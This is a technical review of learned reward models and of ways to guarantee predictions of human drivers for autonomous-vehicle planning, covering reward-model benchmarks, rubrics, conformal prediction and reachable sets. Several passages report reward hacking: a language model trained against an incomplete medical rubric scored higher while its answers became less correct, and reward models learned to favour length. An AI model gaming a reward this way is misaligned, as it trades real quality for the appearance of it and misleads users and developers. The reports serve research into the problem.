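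People still make important design choices when they write the annotators' guidelines and choose the language model to build on. The guidelines may settle whether a polite refusal beats a helpful but risky answer. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter language model judged mathematics better than others built on 70-billion-parameter models, because the smaller model was itself strong at mathematics. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models can also inherit values from the language model they are built on.

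A third choice is to give each answer a single score. Wang and colleagues point out that a fluent answer with a factual error and a correct but incomplete one can then receive the same score for different reasons. They replaced the single score with five, for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and used their average as the reward.

### How often the models are right

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. The best model in 2025 was right 98.4% of the time when the wrong answers were off topic, but only 66.3% of the time when the prompt contained an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

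Newer systems do well on tests with two answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge, a language model that reads the answers and gives a verdict, and reports its results on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a polished style can hide an error. For tasks an AI carries out on a computer, *OSReward* (2026) found that the best judge was right 89.7% of the time, just under the 90% or so that developers commonly want before they use a judge for training.

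Accuracy is lower when the right answer is whichever one a person preferred. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty reward models. The one with the best average scored 82.6% on RM-Bench but 70.6% on PPE, a set of human preferences. *DualEval* (2026) tested two models on real users' choices. A proprietary model predicted 71.5% to 87.5% of them, depending on the subject, and a public one predicted 57.3% to 70.8%. The 87.5% figure comes from only 120 pairs, so its margin of error is about six points either way.

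Reward models also perform poorly when the best answer depends on who is asking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used language models to write four answers to each question in different styles, then a prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop.

| Test | Guessing | Model | Accuracy |
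|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 50% | the 2026 judge | 90.8% |
| JudgeBench | 50% | the 2026 judge | 88.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | about 25% | best in 2025 | 84.1% |
| PPE human preferences | 50% | best average of some twenty | 70.6% |
| RMGAP, two answers | 50% | best of 24 | 70.0% |
| RMGAP, four answers | 25% | best of 24 | 49.3% |

The last two rows matter for planning. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly puts the right answer first among four less than half the time, because the right answer has to score higher than all three others. A planner that chooses among thousands of trajectories has many more chances to pick one the model overvalues.

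### When annotators disagree

Part of the shortfall on human preferences comes from disagreement among annotators. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% in a widely used dataset from Anthropic. In another dataset, several people rated the same answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers. Disagreement depends on what annotators are asked to judge, though. In a third dataset, they agreed fully on harmlessness for 87% of the examples.

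Researchers often treat the rate at which human annotators agree as an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs of research reports on average, which the paper describes as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Its system reached 65.68%, apparently close to that limit.

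The true ceiling is probably higher, because a model that always picks the more popular report can match a randomly chosen expert more often than two experts match each other. If 83% of experts favour the same report in every pair, two experts agree about 71% of the time, but the model matches an expert 83% of the time. The ceiling is as low as 71.4% only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others. The system therefore had between 6 and 17 points left to gain. *TripScore* (2025) makes a similar correction for travel plans, where 71.7% agreement among annotators choosing from three options gives a ceiling of about 84%.

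Some disagreement is noise, but some reflects lasting differences between people that the dataset doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that when such differences are hidden, Bradley–Terry training implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, as Wang and colleagues summarise the result. Under this voting rule, an option's score depends on how often it beats others, not by how much.

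Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and each person always chooses the answer they prefer. The fitted score for A is 0.41 higher, however strongly the minority prefers B. The model correctly predicts that 60% of choices will go to A, but it is wrong about every individual because it gives each of them a 60% chance of choosing A. If A were yielding and B were closing the gap, a verifier would need to know that 40% of drivers reliably close it.

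More recent models are designed to keep this information. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model produces a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one. These scores fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings. The clusters therefore track disagreement, but they are also common when people broadly agree. With the same training data, the model averaged 66.2% over six measures, compared with 62.3% for an older model that gives each answer fixed scores. The best conventional model, trained on different data, averaged 76.9%.

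The spread was more useful for identifying comparisons the model was likely to get wrong. When the researchers set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons the model was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

Disagreement also makes it harder to measure how good a reward model is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human scores for 500 items. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation was 0.246 overall and 0.108 on the 65% of items with the most disagreement. Some of this drop is unavoidable because an average of conflicting ratings is a noisier target.

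### Unfamiliar answers and over-optimisation

Reward models trained on large datasets can still lose accuracy when their input changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model with 72.3% accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced accuracy to 65.69%, and translating the prompts reduced it to 70.29%.

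Training a language model to earn a high reward changes the reward model's input much more systematically. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect using a second reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their finding that, past a certain point, further optimisation against the learned reward lowered the true one, an effect called *over-optimisation*. Researchers responded in 2024 with methods such as combining several reward models and limiting the information a reward model can use.

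A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always train a better language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the language models trained with them.

Malik and colleagues found that the value of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, depends on how developers use the reward model. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 finished answers, their benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark gave similarly good results, provided they came from the same family as the language model and had been trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring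 reward models often failed to improve the language model.

The white car's planner and a falsifier also search against a learned reward, which is closer to training against it than to using it to pick from 16 finished answers.

### Written criteria as features

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers went back to explicit features in the form of *rubrics*, which are lists of written criteria such as "names the main side effects". A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual reward as

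R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. This is the linear reward model again, with a sentence in place of each formula. The weights usually come with the rubric, but *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fits them to preference data, much as IRL fits weights to demonstrations.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, observe that feature design has shifted from building extractors by hand to writing prompts that elicit the desired features. They trained one network to distinguish human-written stories from generated ones and rewarded another for fooling it. When the first network was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Training went better when a language model first summarised each story's plot, style, tone and similar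 aspects. The summary prompt served as a feature list, because the first network could not use anything the summary left out.

#### Do rubrics improve accuracy?

How much a rubric helps a judge depends on who writes it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Each judge worked without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one human experts wrote from the instruction alone.

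| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The figures without a rubric are low partly because many of the chosen pairs contain a bad answer that is longer, better formatted or more confident than the good one. The gap between the last two columns is more informative because only the criteria differ between them.

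The judges' rubrics were long but incomplete. Five methods of generating them recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched no human criterion. For example, one user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric had the judge check the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

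Generating more rubrics did not make up for the missing criteria. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Adding human criteria raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight. Some of the remaining errors came from judges that identified an answer's failure on an essential criterion but chose it anyway for other merits.

Generated rubrics can reduce accuracy on less selective tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote its own rubric first, while a stronger judge's accuracy hardly changed. A language model classified a sample of the small judge's failures and labelled 34.2% of them "missing criteria". A rubric written before anyone has seen the answers can easily omit the point on which they differ. *OpenRubrics* (2025)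 addresses this by comparing chosen and rejected answers to derive the criteria for its training data.

#### Optimising an incomplete rubric

A missing criterion does more damage once a language model is trained against the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions and compared it with the original. Three leading language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

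After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding faults. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations, and since every judge was a language model, the judges may share blind spots.

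The same experiments distinguish a missing feature from a badly measured one. The share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% when training used a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Better grading therefore fixed much of the measurement error, but the trained model still did worse than the original model when the judges had no rubric.

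A complete rubric can also fail when its score is a weighted sum, because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. If the critical criterion has weight 4 and six easy ones have weight 1 each, an answer that meets only the easy ones scores 0.6, while one that meets the critical criterion and one easy one scores 0.5. The paper addresses this by grouping criteria that must all hold. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out some criteria at random at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, but this can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

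### Missing features or missing data

One interpretation of these results is that, at scale, the main limit is data coverage rather than features. A large network already represents most of what people care about in an answer, so it mainly needs examples that show what matters and when. The best evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who used 100 labelled cases per subject to write reusable instructions for a judge. The instructions raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on RewardBench 2, excluding one of its six parts, from 68.3% to 86.8% with no change to the network. The judge could already detect the relevant differences but had not been using them well.

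A less optimistic interpretation is that scale only makes missing features harder to see. Readers can see that the list of five driving features leaves out motorway exits, but they cannot check 49,152 unlabelled numbers in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and that a model with high accuracy on held-out data can still fail systematically for a minority of raters. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a higher benchmark score does not always mean less social bias.

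The right interpretation of an error depends on whether the model's input contains the information needed to avoid it. In RMGAP, the prompt makes clear which style the user wants, so better training data could fix the errors. But if two annotators with different tastes read the same prompt, nothing in the input distinguishes them, and more labels only give a better estimate of how many people share each taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests preferences that vary from person to person, and the best of the leading models scored below 76% in every subject. Waymo's networks had the same limit with pedestrians because their input didn't include where a person was looking.

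An engineer who replaces hand-coded driving features with a network still has to decide what to record, and needs data on tight gaps and other rare situations. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds that trust in a learned judge depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data. It lists three ways to test a learned judge: comparing it with human labels, measuring how well a robot trained on it performs, and searching for inputs that it scores wrongly. Most reward-model benchmarks use the first, but the third is closer to what a planner does with a learned driver model.

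## What a guarantee on prediction accuracy requires

Because a benchmark score only measures accuracy on past cases, guaranteeing a prediction about a new driver requires a further assumption. It can be about how the new driver relates to the recorded drivers, or about the physical limits of the car. Methods differ in which assumption they make and in what happens when the reward model lacks a feature.

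### A reward error bound for every trajectory

The falsification theorem gives a guarantee, even with missing features, if δ is valid for every trajectory and the search also allows for the driver's inconsistency. Such a δ is hard to establish because an engineer can test only finitely many trajectories, and bounding the error on the rest requires assuming that it changes slowly between neighbouring trajectories. Even with that assumption, there are too many trajectories to test, since five time steps of steering and acceleration make ten numbers, and a grid with only ten values for each contains ten billion trajectories.

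The assumption is also least plausible where a feature is missing. Suppose drivers treat a solid lane marking as a barrier and the model has no feature for markings. Two trajectories a few centimetres apart, on either side of the line, can then have very different errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the error in predicted behaviour directly, so it doesn't require the true reward. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version in which an engineer fits the model to one part of the recordings and uses the rest, the calibration data, to measure the model's error.

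Each calibration encounter gets a score, such as the largest distance at any moment between the predicted path and the path the driver took. Let n be the number of calibration scores and S the score of a new encounter. The method assumes that the n + 1 encounters are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent encounters from one unchanging population meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so, ignoring ties,

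P(S is among the k smallest) = k/(n + 1).

S is among the k smallest exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. For a coverage guarantee of 1 − α, where α is the allowed miss rate, the engineer therefore chooses

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and uses the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold q. The predicted region consists of all paths that stay within q of the prediction, and it contains the new driver's path with probability at least 1 − α.

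With 99 calibration encounters and a 90% target, k is 90, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest calibration error. If k exceeds the number of encounters n, no calibration error is large enough, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets q to infinity, so the region contains every path. A finite threshold requires α(n + 1) ≥ 1, where α is the allowed miss rate. For 99.9% coverage, n must be at least 999. With exactly 999 encounters, q is the largest error among them, so one odd recording can determine the size of the region.

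The derivation makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a reward model with missing features. But a missing feature increases some of the scores, which increases q and may make the region too large to be useful. If q is 3 metres and lanes are about 4 metres wide, the orange driver's region extends well into the next lane, and the white car can rarely move over.

An engineer could also apply the method to falsification. The score would be how far the learned reward of a driver's actual trajectory falls below the best available reward. The threshold q would replace 2δ in the search and account for both missing features and inconsistency, but it could be very large. For the earlier driver, who chooses ten values and behaves exactly as the noisily rational model predicts, q would be about 8 for 90% coverage and about 15 for 99.9%, whereas Sadigh and colleagues searched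 within 0.2. The lane change fails once the allowance exceeds 0.22, so it would fail at both coverage levels.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration datasets that the engineer might have collected. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that an engineer usually has only one dataset, and they use a version of the guarantee that applies to that dataset. By that calculation, 37% of calibration sets with 999 trajectories give a region whose true coverage is below 99.9%. To be 95% confident of reaching 99.9%, an engineer needs 2,995 trajectories.

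### Coverage on average and coverage in each situation

A region with 99% coverage can fail every time in a situation that makes up 1% of encounters. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. Similarly, the region could contain every driver's path in light traffic but miss the path of every driver who closes a tight gap.

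*Conditional coverage* is a guarantee that holds in each situation separately. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, without assumptions about how behaviour varies, this guarantee is possible only if the regions are infinitely large on average.

If speed and gap vary continuously, a finite dataset almost certainly contains no encounter within some tiny range around any given combination of them. The data would then be the same whether drivers in that range behaved normally or swerved by a kilometre. A method with conditional coverage would have to include the kilometre swerve with probability at least 1 − α if drivers did swerve, and because the data would be the same, it would also have to do so if they didn't. The same argument applies to every other distance, so the expected size of the region has no limit. Physics limits how far a real car can swerve, but the method would still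 have to allow for almost anything physically possible.

A weaker requirement is coverage in every group that makes up at least a given share of cases. An engineer who wants 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% can ask for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would amount to at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that protects every possible group can produce substantially smaller regions on average than this one does. For 99% coverage in every group of at least 1%, the engineer would need 99.99% coverage overall, which requires at least 9,999 calibration trajectories.

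Coverage is easier to guarantee for groups chosen in advance. An engineer can calibrate predictions for tight gaps separately from those for open road, and 99.9% coverage in tight gaps then requires 999 recordings of them. If tight gaps make up 1% of encounters, collecting 999 at random takes about 100,000 recordings.

Separate calibration doesn't help with a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose one driver in 200 always speeds up when another car tries to move in, and nothing in the recordings distinguishes these drivers beforehand. A 99% region can miss all of them, and the engineer can't form a separate group for them. Conformal prediction's guarantee therefore holds on average despite a missing feature, but it doesn't extend to the specific encounters where that feature decides what happens.

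### How interaction invalidates the calibration data

The white car's planner uses the predicted region, which can undermine the guarantee. Suppose an engineer records drivers around the white car, finds that q is 1 metre and sets the planner to keep that margin. The car now starts its lane changes at different moments, so other drivers respond differently. The recorded drivers were reacting to the car's old behaviour, so the old and new encounters are not exchangeable. New recordings would give a new q, which would change the plan again.

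*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Its example is a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not cross if the car accelerated.

A guarantee does not strictly require exchangeability. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) shows that a valid conformal region exists for any joint distribution of the data, so the remaining question is whether anyone can compute it. One approach is to give more weight to calibration encounters that the new plan makes more likely. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights calibration data to account for changes that an agent's own policy causes. According to the paper, estimating the required probability ratios was a bottleneck for earlier methods when there were many possible actions.

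Reweighting can work on the road if drivers still respond the same way to the same movements of the white car, and if the old plan sometimes produced the movements that the new plan produces. If the white car never merged early under the old plan, there are no recordings of drivers responding to an early merge to reweight.

### Recalibrating as the plan changes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead add an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour. Planning proceeds in rounds. The car starts with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and its plan avoids every path within r of the prediction. It carries out the plan many times, and the recorded responses give a threshold q that is valid for that plan. The next radius then has to satisfy

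next radius ≥ q + sensitivity × change in plan,

where the sensitivity is the most that a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's actions.

The change in plan itself depends on the next radius. To deal with this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also assume a limit on how much the plan can change per unit of radius. Multiplying that limit by the sensitivity gives a number κ. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than r, the smallest radius that is certain to be enough is

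(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

For example, if r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.3, the next radius is 1.23 metres. Simple recalibration would use 1 metre, which is valid only for the old plan. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3.

The sensitivity limit is a strong assumption about people. A driver may give way to the white car, then go if it hesitates slightly too long. Near that point, a tiny change in the white car's approach moves her path by many metres. An engineer can estimate the sensitivity from data, but the guarantee relies on a limit that holds everywhere.

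One experiment tested the effect of a missing feature. A simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the researchers left this reaction out of the predictor. With a target of 90% coverage and 1,000 runs per round, the corrected method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating once and keeping a radius of about 0.54 also left coverage near zero. The corrected method worked despite the missing reaction because it collected new data after each change of plan and used a valid limit on the sensitivity. That limit can be calculated from a simulated pedestrian's equations, but no such equations are available for real pedestrians.

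A second experiment, with simulated quadcopters, provides weaker evidence of safety. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre and coverage stayed above 90%, but none of the methods tested, including the uncorrected ones, led to a safety violation. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so there was little danger to prevent. κ was 0.6, so the proof that the radius settles didn't apply, although the radius did settle in practice.

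High coverage would also require many runs. To give 95% confidence in each round, the method lowers the allowed miss rate by an amount that shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 1,000 runs, a target of 10% becomes 6.1%. For a target of 0.1%, the lowered rate is positive only with more than about 1.5 million runs per round. Much of this requirement comes from a loose statistical bound, since the calculation behind the figure of 2,995 trajectories requires far fewer runs.

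#### Waiting for the behaviour to settle

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they smooth each update instead of adding an allowance for the next change of plan. They prove that the process settles if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. One is how far the threshold moves when behaviour changes, and the other is how far behaviour moves when the threshold changes. They tested the method on simulated vehicles that reacted to each other.

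| Vehicles and target miss rate | Calibration | Predictions that missed | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, 15% | repeated | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, 15% | repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | once | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| Three, 10% | repeated | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, 10% | repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

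A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes deadlocked, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring interaction errs on the safe side. The collision rates are weak evidence of differences between methods, because 0.5% and 1.5% of the 200 two-vehicle test runs are only one run and three runs.

With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining slightly exceeded the target miss rate. When Binny and Dixit ran it for longer, its regions began to change again, so the point where it had stopped was unstable. The guarantee applies only once the behaviour has settled.

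Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that settling eventually doesn't ensure coverage after each update, and that some adaptive methods guarantee only long-run average coverage, which allows many misses in a row. They extend the allowance for changed plans to teams of robots, and they too need a bound on how sensitive the errors are to each update.

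#### Changes from outside

Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the car's plan. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume in *When Environments Shift* that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, tracks the change. They train a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the current value of that quantity, then raise the threshold to allow for a limited difference between synthetic and real behaviour.

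If drivers change because of something nobody measures, that limit has to be large enough to cover the effect, and choosing the limit presents the same problem as choosing δ. Implementation can also weaken the guarantee. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the robot doesn't exactly meet its 99% safety target because it relies on a neural network's imperfect estimates of the safety margin during operation.

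### Worst-case reachable sets

A guarantee can do without recordings if it relies on what people are physically able to do. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the standard equation for the value V of a state x:

V(x) = min{g(x), max over robot actions of min over human actions of V(next state)}.

Here g(x) is the margin by which the current state avoids a collision or another failure. The equation models the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to maximize the smallest future margin and the person tries to minimize it. If V(x) is zero or more, the robot can stay safe whatever the person does.

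The calculation needs correct equations of motion and correct limits on the person's actions. If it assumes that a pedestrian moves at no more than 2 metres per second, the guarantee does not cover one who runs. Missing reward features don't affect the guarantee, because the calculation doesn't use a reward for the person.

The set of places a person could reach grows quickly. Someone standing in the middle of a room 3.66 metres square and walking at 1 metre per second can reach any point in it within 2.6 seconds, so a robot that had to avoid every such point would have nowhere to go. The computation is also demanding. According to Hu, standard grid methods can't practically handle more than seven dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V in larger problems, but the approximation alone carries no guarantee.

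#### Margins that widen when the model fails

A robot can use a narrow prediction while the person behaves as expected and widen it when she doesn't. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). They estimate a confidence parameter, as in the robot-arm experiments, but update it continually as the person moves. Older observations gradually lose influence, so confidence can recover.

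Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation with a quadcopter flying through the same space. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter's model didn't include. The quadcopter with adaptive confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while those with permanently high or low confidence came closer. The adaptive one also reached its goal sooner. In another test, people walked to a destination missing from the model. All three quadcopters kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

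The robot with low confidence came surprisingly close, possibly because a low-confidence model predicts nearly random movement, which doesn't carry a person far. Someone who walks at 1 metre per second and picks a random direction every half second is typically about 1.4 metres from the start after four seconds, while someone walking straight at the same speed is 4 metres away. The reachable sets that Bansal and colleagues compute avoid this problem because they include the straight walk too. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) presents a method that combines reachable sets with a changing level of confidence and updates safety assurances in real time.

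Fisac and colleagues planned for a collision probability of at most 1%, but that figure depends on the model of the person and on an approximation they describe as optimistic. The robot uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If the risks at two moments are 1% each and independent, the true total is nearly 2%. Frequent replanning can reduce the danger.

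Adaptive confidence can reveal a missing feature only after the feature has changed someone's behaviour. The walkers left their expected route early enough for the quadcopter to respond. But a driver who behaves normally until the white car begins to merge gives no early warning, so a robot that becomes cautious when she accelerates may be too late. The replayed walkers also couldn't react to the robot, so the experiment didn't test interaction.

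### Verifying a filter that learns about the person

A *safety filter* lets a robot follow its usual plan and overrides that plan when the next action looks too dangerous. Hu verifies a filter that is less cautious than worst-case analysis because it learns what kind of person the robot is facing. In a simulated road crossing, the person is either a pedestrian or a Segway rider, heading for one of nine destinations. The filter ignores the actions associated with a type of person once the probability of that type falls below a threshold.

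The filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials against a simulated opponent trained to cause failures, compared with 77.7% for a filter that couldn't learn about the person. The opponent had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car uncertain about the opponent's type.

Hu then used conformal prediction to certify the filter. With slightly stricter settings, 438 of 20,000 simulated runs were unsafe, which gave a certified safety level of 97.34%. In 475 of the runs, the opponent took an action the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those runs were unsafe.

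A separate classifier could predict from the starting conditions which runs were likely to involve such a mistake. When Hu certified only the starting conditions that the classifier accepted, the number of unsafe runs fell to 107 out of 20,000 and the certified level rose to 99.21%. Each certificate holds with 99.999% confidence. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting conditions, and in those the car would have to use a more cautious filter or hand control to a human driver.

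A type of person missing from the filter's list is like a missing feature. If someone on an electric scooter moves like neither a pedestrian nor a Segway rider, the filter may rule out what they do next. The certificate covers such mistakes only to the extent that the simulated opponent causes them. It also assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed and that the filter's interventions don't change the distribution of encounters. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures than the trained opponent. This argument is plausible for deliberate attacks, but a distracted person may do something no attacker would choose.

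### Finite-state models of people

Formal verification tools work well with systems that have a limited number of states. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) build such a model of a driver following another car. They take the driver's behaviour from a simulation in ACT-R, a software framework that models perception, memory and decisions in steps of about 50 milliseconds.

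The L* algorithm learns a model of the simulated driver by giving the driver sequences of inputs and recording the outputs. The inputs are four levels of headway, which is the time the driver would take to reach the current position of the car ahead. The outputs include the chosen acceleration. If two input histories lead to the same outputs in every later test, the algorithm treats them as the same state. The learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and input.

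The researchers then combined this model with models of the two cars, sensor errors and an automated assistant that can do nothing, warn the driver or brake. The verification tool UPPAAL treats the combination as a game and searches for a strategy that lets the assistant win whatever the other parts do. It found one that keeps the following car's position behind the leading car's all the way to the destination. As written, this property does not account for the length of a car, so a real safety requirement would have to be stricter.

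The strategy is certain to work only if the driver behaves as the 13-state model does. That model approximates a simulation, which itself approximates people. The researchers checked the model against the simulation with random tests, which can miss differences. They propose running the strategy with the full simulation and using any failures to refine the model. They did not apply this refinement in the study, and they say it isn't guaranteed to converge.

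This approach can't account for a feature that isn't among the inputs. A driver may brake later while talking to a passenger, but a sequence of headway levels can't represent the conversation. An engineer could add an input for distraction or allow several responses to the same headway, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover responses that the model doesn't contain.

### How many encounters rule out a rare failure

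Engineers can also test the whole system and count failures, without relying on a model of the person at all. Suppose the true failure rate per encounter is f. The probability of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, an engineer needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

f ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Binny and Dixit's experiment included 200 two-vehicle test runs without a collision. By Hu's certification formula, these runs show only that the collision rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

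| Rate to rule out | Encounters, with no failures | Encounters, with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making 20 lane changes a day, would take 150 days to complete three million. If only lane changes into tight gaps count, and they make up 1% of the total, the same fleet would take about 41 years. A coverage guarantee of 99.9% is much easier to obtain, but at the same daily rate it allows a driver to leave the predicted region about once every 50 days. The guarantee doesn't ensure that these misses are harmless, though most of them might be.

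The test includes the effects of missing features if those effects occur as often in the test as they will in use. It is harder to ensure that encounters are independent, as the two Waymo collisions with the same towed pickup showed. A software update that changes how the car drives can make earlier encounters unrepresentative, for the same reason that a new plan invalidates calibration data. Simulation can produce millions of encounters quickly, but the result then applies only to the simulated drivers.

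### How accurate the model has to be

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that modelling effort should go to the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether an interaction succeeds, so a model doesn't need to be equally accurate about everything. A robot that helps someone make tea needs to move in ways she quickly understands, but it doesn't need a model of how she moves her arms, as a robot that hands her dishes would.

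A simple driver model may be enough for following another car, as long as it includes occasional late reactions and hard braking. Lane changes require a more complex model, because drivers signal their intentions and expect others to respond. To find out what a model must include, Markkula and Dogar suggest asking how far one aspect of human behaviour can be simplified before the outcome changes noticeably.

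The two driving cases that Sadigh and colleagues tested support this view, because the intersection requires a reward model more than four times as accurate as the lane change does. An engineer with limited time should improve the model's predictions at intersections first.

The objection is that nobody has a complete list of the important aspects in advance. Markkula and Dogar accept much of this. They call finding those aspects a difficult research question that differs between settings, and warn that a machine-learned model won't identify them by itself. Until someone has done that research, they say, nobody can know whether such a model is fit for purpose.

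One method they propose is to remove parts of a model and see which removals change the outcome. This can rank the model's existing parts but can't reveal a missing one. If Uber's model had no way to predict the paths of pedestrians away from crossings, no such test would have revealed that gap. Studies of how people interact with each other could reveal more, though a vehicle towed backwards at an angle might never appear in them.

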